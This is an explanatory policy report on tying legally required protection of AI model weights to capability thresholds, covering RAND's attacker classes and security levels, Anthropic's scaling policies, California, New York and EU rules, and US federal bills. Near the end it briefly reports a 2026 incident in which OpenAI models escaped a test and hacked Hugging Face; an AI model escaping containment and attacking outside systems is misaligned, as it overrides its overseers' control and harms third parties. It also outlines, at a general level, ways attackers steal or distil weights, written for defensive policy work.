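# Linking legally required weight security levels to model capability thresholds

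## Model weights, security levels and capability thresholds

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some proposals for regulating AI would legally require stronger protection of the weights as the model becomes more dangerous. Ordinary corporate security might be enough for a model that drafts emails, while a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon would need protection against criminal gangs, or perhaps foreign intelligence services.

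Such a rule links a scale of danger to a scale of protection, and the two were developed separately. RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, published the usual scale of protection in 2024. The scales of danger come mostly from AI developers' voluntary policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research center.

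### What a thief gains

A trained model's weights are stored in a file, which runs to terabytes for leading models. The weights are the product of nearly everything expensive about building a model, including computing power, data and improvements in method. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs but would still have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (its structure before training), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

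*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from RAND, compares stolen weights with stolen research methods. A new training method is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability".

A developer cannot get stolen weights back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can make further copies faster than anyone can trace them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, based on press coverage of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a product, but it has no comparable way to remove a file from an unknown server abroad. Penalties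 after a theft may deter other developers from carelessness, but they don't undo the theft, so the proposals concentrate on what a developer must have in place beforehand.

The safeguards that developers describe most often in public give no help here, because they run on the developer's own servers. When a customer uses a model through an app, each request passes through machines that the developer controls. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of defense at that point:

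- access controls that vary with the type of user;
- classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers as they pass;
- slower monitoring that analyzes the answers more closely;
- a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's restrictions.

Classifiers and account suspensions are not part of the weight file, so a thief who runs the model on private hardware avoids both. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but the thief can remove its effect with further training. Models with openly published weights have the same weakness, as indicated by the title of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

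### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND based its scale of protection on what attackers can do. After interviewing 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, it sorted possible attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People | Time and budget | Starting position | Typical examples |
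|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
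| OC4 | 100 people with skills from hacking to human intelligence | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to build | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

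The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, so a law that requires protection "one level higher" would demand much more at some points on the scale than at others. The classes also describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 efforts for a handful of targets. A statute that required protection "against state actors" would therefore leave unclear whether it meant OC4 or OC5.

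RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could get at the weights, in nine categories, the last of which is specific to AI. Several categories are common in corporate breaches: running unauthorized code, compromising employees' credentials, and breaking or bypassing the access control system. Others involve suppliers, eavesdropping, or physical entry, which ranges from a planted device to a military takeover of the building. Another category, human intelligence, covers bribery, extortion and placing trained candidates in sensitive jobs.

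In distillation, an outsider trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which requires no break-in. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation, not a copy of the original file, so a legal duty that applied only to the storage of weights would not cover it.

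The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND generally placed a countermeasure in the lowest security level whose matching attacker could feasibly use the vector, then adjusted the results with the experts. It also warned that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent encryption does not keep a model secure if the company has forgotten a badly protected copy of the weights.

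### What each security level should withstand

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker, and each level includes the controls of those beneath it. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them WSL1 to WSL5, to keep them apart from a parallel set of levels for research secrets.)

SL1 should stop amateurs. A typical control is multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. RAND considers SL1 sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

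SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. At this level the weights stay on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. SL2 does not cover attacks by insiders, although RAND names insiders among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3, the threats are cybercrime syndicates and the company's own staff. Authorized employees can work with the model only through a software interface that makes it harder to copy the weights illegitimately.

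SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software alone for critical protections. One of its controls is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. Because the weight file is so large, this limit makes it slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy out. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were highly effective and barely hindered legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed it.

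SL5 is meant to defend against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. In 2024, RAND judged this level impossible to achieve at the time and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A legislature that made SL4 or SL5 compulsory would in effect be taking a side in that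 dispute.

RAND describes its lists of controls as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says that the levels do not in themselves imply how much security any model needs. Someone drafting a legal requirement can use the levels to see roughly what it takes to stop a given attacker, but needs a measure of danger to decide which models warrant that effort.

### Capability thresholds and determinations

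A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It is set before a model exists and applies to every model. A capability determination is the formal finding, based on tests, that a particular model has or has not reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since superseded, set a capability threshold that covered biological weapons. A model reached this first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The threshold therefore specified who receives the help, how much help counts and how far it must extend. For biology, evaluators would test how much closer the model brings such people to a working weapon.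 If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently below the threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it.

Cyber capabilities are harder to define. The same policy described a dangerous level of skill as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for instance by discovering chains of zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the vendor). But Anthropic listed this as a capability to investigate and set no threshold for it, partly because defenders might use the same skills. A lawmaker who wanted a cyber threshold would have to turn the description into a criterion that a model either meets or does not. One possible criterion is the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network through previously unknown flaws, without expert help. The determination would then be a finding that a named model did or did not do this under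 stated test conditions.

Real determinations tend to be less clear-cut than these examples suggest. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, which the policy defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the same statement, it conceded that the threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A law that bases expensive duties on such findings will therefore rely on expert judgment.

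### How AI Safety Levels differ from security levels

Anthropic's policy linked its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are easily confused with SLs because the names are similar. An ASL sets out the safeguards a model needs given its dangerous capabilities, including protection of the weights and measures against misuse by ordinary customers, such as classifiers. An SL covers only security and is defined by the attackers it must withstand, so it means the same thing however dangerous the model is. Levels with the same number are not reliably equivalent either. Both ASL-3 and SL3 concern attackers below the level of leading states, but SL3 covers insiders as senior as a member of the research team, while Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. A bill that treated ASLs and SLs as synonyms would therefore contain a loophole.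 Anthropic now uses ASLs only for safeguards already in place because it found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### The six parts of a linking rule

Any rule that requires stronger weight security for more dangerous models needs six parts, which the later sections cover in turn.

1. A trigger brings a model within reach of the rule. It could be a test result, or the number of computing operations used in training.
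2. A hazard scale sets out the capability thresholds, in words precise enough to test against.
3. A matched protection scale gives the security level for each threshold. RAND's levels are the obvious candidate, but RAND left the matching to others.
4. A decider makes the capability determination and so puts the model in a tier, the class that fixes its security level. This could be the developer, a government agency or an independent evaluator.
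5. A starting time fixes when the protection must be in place. If the duty begins only at public release, a thief can take the weights while the developer is still testing them.
6. A check establishes whether the developer has really reached the required level, with consequences if it has not.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a version of nearly all of these. A fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods), or six months of accumulated improvements, triggered a full assessment. The capability thresholds formed the hazard scale, and the ASLs formed the protection scale. The company could deploy or store a model above a threshold once the matching safeguards were in place, and it promised interim measures if it could not implement them immediately. But Anthropic also made the decisions itself, and no outside authority could penalize it for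 falling short. It could also rewrite the rule, as it did in February 2026.

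## What laws and bills require as of December 2026

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make developers of the most advanced AI models address the security of their weights. None of these laws sets a numbered security level or states how capable a model must be before stronger protection is required. The developer usually decides both. Some US federal proposals would give the government part of that decision, but Congress has not passed any of them.

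The EU's law comes with a voluntary code of practice, whose security rules appear in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The main U.S. federal text from summer 2026 is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create national duties similar to California's. A November policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), goes further and would have federal agencies match safeguards to levels of danger. These instruments differ on four questions.

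| Instrument and status | Does it require weight security? | Does it name a level? | Must protection rise with capability? | Whose thresholds count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes, through the developer's own framework | No | No | The developer's |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) | Yes, in much the same way | No | No | The developer's |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Yes, at an "adequate" level | No | Only as far as "adequate" implies it | The article sets none for security |
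| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | No, but the developer must name the attackers | Yes, in steps that the developer defines | The developer's, which it must justify to the EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (bill, since revised) | Yes, through the developer's own framework | No, though regulations might | No, though regulations might | The developer's, subject to federal minimum requirements |
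| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (proposal, not a bill) | Yes, including protection from theft | Agencies would set hazard levels and safeguards | Yes | The government's |

### State laws hold developers to their own plans

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that states its risk thresholds, assessments and safeguards. The framework must cover the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

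The statute does not tie weight security to capability thresholds. It allows a developer to divide its thresholds into tiers, and it requires the developer to describe how its safeguards follow from its assessments. But a developer could meet that requirement with classifiers alone and keep the same weight security for every model.

Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and both find that their model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In its framework, one company promised to protect models with that capability against criminal hacking groups, which is roughly SL3, while the other promised roughly SL2 for everything it trains. Both comply with SB 53 as long as they do what they promised. If the first company misses SL3 but has better security than the second, only the first has broken the law, and it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

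The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Publication creates pressure to promise more, because outsiders can compare companies' frameworks. However, companies may redact details to protect trade secrets and their own cybersecurity, and weight security details are an obvious candidate.

Two points in SB 53's wording matter to anyone drafting a similar law. The first is the word "unreleased", which could describe either a model or its weights. A model that customers use through an app has been released in the everyday sense, even though its weights never leave the developer's servers. The more sensible reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights, so that the law still covers such a model, but "nonpublic weights" would be clearer. The second is the definition of the critical safety incidents that developers must report to the state. The heading for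 theft of weights applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovered a theft before anyone had misused the copy could conclude that this heading did not apply.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, called for protections against unauthorized access by sophisticated attackers as well as ordinary ones. That wording did not name a security level, but it gave some indication of whom the security had to stop. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, largely adopts California's approach.

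Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, enacted in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. A developer subject to all three states' laws should compare the Illinois wording on weights with California's before relying on a single framework.

### The EU requires "adequate" security

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the EU market. Since August 2025, their providers have had to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for both the model and its physical infrastructure.

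Under this article, unlike under California's approach, a provider can fully follow its own security plan and still break the law if the plan is inadequate. But the article does not define "adequate" in terms of an attacker or a list of controls. A regulator could reasonably argue that a model able to help build weapons needs better protection than one that cannot. The provider could answer that the article does not specify how much better that protection must be.

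The Code of Practice describes that duty in more detail. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. In an accompanying statement, the chairs of the security chapter call the Code a "voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. Providers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. Those that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that they have another adequate way of doing so.

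### The Code's Security Goal

The Code addresses weight security in Commitment 6, which requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout each model's lifecycle, so that the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable. Because it mentions access, the commitment is broader than SB 53, which refers to modification and transfer. The Code's wording would clearly cover an intruder who used a model on the developer's own servers without copying it.

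Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Signatories must choose them "taking into account at least the current and expected capabilities of their models".

This resembles RAND's scale, which also starts from the attacker, but the Code does not use RAND's classes and its categories are much wider. "Non-state external threats" could mean anyone from a hobbyist at OC1 to a well-funded criminal group at OC3, and "insider threats" could mean anyone from a contractor with limited access to a senior member of the research team. The Code requires some protection against insiders but does not specify whether a developer may exclude the most sophisticated ones, as Anthropic did in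 its ASL-3 standard.

The Code does not name states. They could count as "other expected threat actors", and a leading developer would have trouble arguing that it did not expect them. Even if they do count, the Code does not specify whether such a developer would need SL4 or SL5.

### How the Code links security to capability

The connection between danger and protection runs through several measures. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" for the risks they identify. These tiers must refer to model capabilities, although a signatory may add other factors, such as risk estimates. They must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. For some risks, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers do not suit them. It has no such choice for the four risks that the Code singles out:

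- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- offensive cyber operations
- harmful manipulation

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's framework must describe, at a high level, which safety and security mitigations the company would need once a model reached each tier. Each developer therefore has to match tiers to safeguards itself.

Suppose a developer defines a tier for models that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Its framework would require protection against criminal groups and rogue employees for models in that tier. If testing placed a new model there, the developer would assess the remaining risk, including the risk that someone steals the weights. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as restricting the model or improving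 security, and then repeat the assessment.

Commitment 6 deals with theft separately, so a developer could not address the risk of theft just by adding filters to its public app, an advantage over SB 53. But the developer defines the tiers, chooses which attackers to consider, and decides how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories with equally dangerous models could still reach different conclusions. The Code limits this freedom somewhat by requiring signatories to justify their criteria, include a safety margin, and give an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

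Under Measure 6.2, security measures "may be staged appropriately in line with the increase in model capabilities". The word "may" lets a developer delay some controls while a model is still weak. The obligation to add them later comes from the Security Goal and the requirement to keep risk acceptable. Someone adapting the Code into a binding rule would probably want a separate sentence stating that protection must increase when a model enters a higher tier.

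The same measure refers to an appendix of specific security mitigations. A signatory may replace a listed control, for example because its infrastructure is organized differently, but the alternative must achieve the same objective. This avoids tying the rule to one technical design, and it requires a regulator to judge whether the alternative is as effective.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. As open models improve, more closed models will fall outside the commitment. The text does not specify how to compare a model that is weaker than the best open one at most tasks but stronger at, for example, designing pathogens. A law that adopts this exemption should compare models on the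 dangerous capability itself.

### Enforcement in the EU

Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including by fines, since August 2, 2026. This does not mean that it has opened a case over weight security, and no decision has yet given "adequate" a more definite meaning that drafters elsewhere could use.

Much will depend on whether the AI Office has staff who can challenge a developer's Security Goal. When a developer's framework promises protection against "non-state external threats", officials need to know enough to ask which threats the developer means and whether the promised controls would stop them. When the Code came out, its chairs recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI and working out what they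 meant for the office.

### The FRONTIER Act would add federal minimum requirements

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill's provisions on weights closely resemble California's. A large frontier developer, which the bill defines by computing power, revenue and spending on AI, would have to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework would describe how the developer identifies its risk thresholds and assesses its models against them, and would cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

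The word "nonpublic" removes the doubt about models that customers can use but not download. Although the bill drops SB 53's reference to internal and external parties, it still covers insiders, because an employee who copied weights without permission would have made an unauthorized transfer. But the omission removes a useful reminder that a framework should address insiders.

The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California's law does. Any unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's storage of a model. Without that provision, a company could argue that a model it had never released posed no danger.

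The largest difference from state law is the role of a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue regulations setting "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" and review them at least once a year. The regulations would have to address every subject a framework must cover, including thresholds and weight security.

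It is unclear whether this power would extend to security levels. On a narrow reading, the Under Secretary could specify only what a framework has to describe. For example, a regulation might require every developer to name the attackers it defends against and list its main controls. The bill's text gives this reading some support. It requires information about how the developer carries out each task, and it refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which does not easily describe thresholds written by the government.

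On a broader reading, the Under Secretary could require developers to commit in their frameworks to at least SL3 for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers must comply with their frameworks, so they would then have to provide that protection. This is a plausible route to a linked rule, but a developer facing a costly new duty would probably challenge it in court. A legislature that wants the official to have this broader power should grant it explicitly, by directing the official to specify the protection required at each capability threshold.

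Another part of the bill could weaken the link between how dangerous a model is and how well it must be protected. Licensed outside verifiers would assess whether very large developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

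A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage after a theft has an expected loss of $10 million. If its anticipated benefits are several billion dollars, it easily passes a test that only compares total benefits with total risks, even if a $1 million security improvement could eliminate most of the danger. The most capable models are likely to have both the greatest benefits and the greatest risks, so this test may not require more security as capability rises. A verifier or a regulation could require more, but the definition does not. A rule that specifies which attacker a developer must stop avoids this problem.

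### Where the federal bills stand

The July text is no longer the current version. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee markup in September, at which members would amend the bill and vote on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He also wanted new provisions on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

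Representative Lori Trahan had put forward a revised bill by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anyone quoting the July provisions on weights should date them and check them against the revision. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said the two were still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. If that is right, the FRONTIER Act is less likely to make a weight security level compulsory.

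The other two proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system, and would let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

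A licensing authority could make good weight security a condition of approval, and a government standard could specify the level. The MONITOR Act would check models at release, but the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also test them before internal use, so that bill could impose security conditions earlier. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California could add a numbered level to SB 53 even if one of them passed. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. In October, a deal looked far off on a separate Senate bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly preparing (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*,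 2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed six principles as a basis for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the committee's October 7 press release, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, summarizes them as mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. The plan also gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

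Under mandatory standards, unlike under SB 53, companies could not comply just by following their own plans. Continuous testing would also suit a rule linking security to capabilities, because a model's capabilities can change during training and after release. But the principles are neither a law nor a bill. To turn them into a weight security rule, Congress would still have to decide which test results require which protections, or authorize an agency to decide.

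### The November proposal for a government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* starts from this idea of matching protection to danger. The document names no author or issuing body, so its political backing is unclear. It argues that AI has no common way to identify when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed safeguards for each level of risk. Without these, it says, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them, and courts struggle more to decide who is liable.

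The proposal would have NIST (the US standards agency), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence, national security and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into effect.

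Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during model development. Their job would include checking that the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft as well as misuse. The proposal compares this to federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and to the Defense Department's practice of stationing staff at contractors' factories.

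This proposal comes closest of these instruments to a full linking rule. Two companies with equally dangerous models would face the same requirements, and neither could lower its obligations by writing a weaker framework. But the proposal describes how to produce a scale without providing one. It sets no capability thresholds and does not specify which attackers a developer would have to stop at any level.

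It is based on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. Both show that a government can tie precautions to danger, but they are less helpful for measuring the danger of an AI model. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which inspectors can measure, while a model's ability to help someone build a weapon has to be estimated from tests whose results can change with the tester's skill.

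Biosafety levels also deal mainly with accidents, protecting laboratory workers and the surrounding community from infection. The United States has separate security rules for certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, with additional requirements for the most dangerous group. These rules are a closer precedent for weight security because they address theft and deliberate misuse.

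Like Anthropic's ASLs, the proposal's single scale would combine protection from theft with protection from misuse. The agencies would need to state the weight security requirement separately at each level. Otherwise, a developer might try to make up for weak protection of the weights with excellent screening of customers' requests.

Six months is a short time for this work because RAND's experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5, the levels the most dangerous models might need. The agencies could publish the lower levels first and mark the upper ones as provisional, but the rules for those models would then be the least certain.

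The proposal is also vague about the consequences for a company that fails to meet its required security level. It discusses civil liability and penalties under the heading of AI for defense, and applies them to companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems. A developer that was fully open about its weak weight security could fall outside all three categories. A bill based on the proposal would need a separate penalty for failing to provide the required protection.

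## Choosing what triggers stronger security

Lawmakers agree more about what frontier developers should do than about which developers should have to do it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of US and foreign texts up to June 2026, found four recurring measures, but the tests for who is covered vary widely. Lawmakers writing a rule on weight security face a similar choice. They can tie the required security level to what a model can do, how much computing went into it or how large its developer is, or they can set one level for every frontier model.

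| Trigger | Cost and earliest use | Ways to game it | Wrongly includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Expensive, and needs at least a partly trained model | Half-hearted testing | Few models, if the tests are good | Abilities nobody tested for |
| Training compute | Cheap, and available from the training plan | Distillation, or leaving operations out of the count | Large but mediocre models | Efficient models |
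| Company size | Very cheap, and available before training | Corporate structure, or the timing of revenue | Rich companies with harmless models | Small developers with dangerous models |
| None (one level for all) | Cheap once the law defines "frontier" | Staying outside that definition | The weaker frontier models | The extra danger of the strongest ones |

### Capability is the right measure but comes late

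Capability is the only one of these triggers that is itself a reason for stronger security. A model that can help a novice obtain a pathogen needs protection regardless of what it cost to train. But evaluators can test a model only once its weights exist, and by then the weights can be stolen. Evaluators can test checkpoints, the copies a developer saves partway through training, but later training may add abilities the checkpoints lacked.

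Capability is also hard to measure, and a developer that would have to pay for a higher security tier benefits from a low score. The simplest way to get a low score is to put little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. A government cannot test every model, so it needs an easier way to decide which ones to test.

### Compute is cheap and early

Before booking chips, a developer estimates how many operations a training run will take, so a security requirement based on compute can begin before the first checkpoint exists. An inspector can compare the developer's figure with records of how many chips ran and for how long.

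Most attempts to game the compute count would exploit the rules on which operations are included. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other substantial modifications along with the original training run. A developer therefore could not avoid the threshold by stopping just below 10^26 operations and doing the rest of the work afterwards. But the definition does not mention the operations a larger model uses to produce training data for a smaller one. A model distilled this way can inherit much of the larger model's ability while its own count stays low.

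A compute threshold can also cover models that do not need stronger security. A badly designed training run can use as many operations as a good one and may produce a model that is not worth stealing.

### How fast a compute threshold loses its meaning

The bigger weakness of a fixed number is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then related a model's place on that scale, C, to its training compute, F:

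C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. At those values, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

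At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A law that kept its threshold at 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover, even if no developer tried to evade it.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues got about ninefold when they looked only at models with the most efficient methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on an older estimate of about threefold.

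| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same capability after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The second column of results is less reliable than the first because many improvements work better in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains this with an invented example, in which a technique that makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations might give only a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20. Someone trying to match a 10^26 model with far less compute would therefore lose part of the benefit. The threshold may erode more slowly at smaller scales as a result, but even at the threefold estimate, it loses most of its meaning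 within two years.

Developers' own figures support this. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, so the FRONTIER Act's broad way of counting would not put those models above the threshold. The largest Claude models may still be above it. If so, Anthropic would be a covered developer, but its smaller models would remain uncovered because the bill defines a "model weight" as a parameter in a model that is itself above 10^26.

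California's SB 53 has already shown this kind of gap. It did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

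Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The tenfold cut would help for only about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold.

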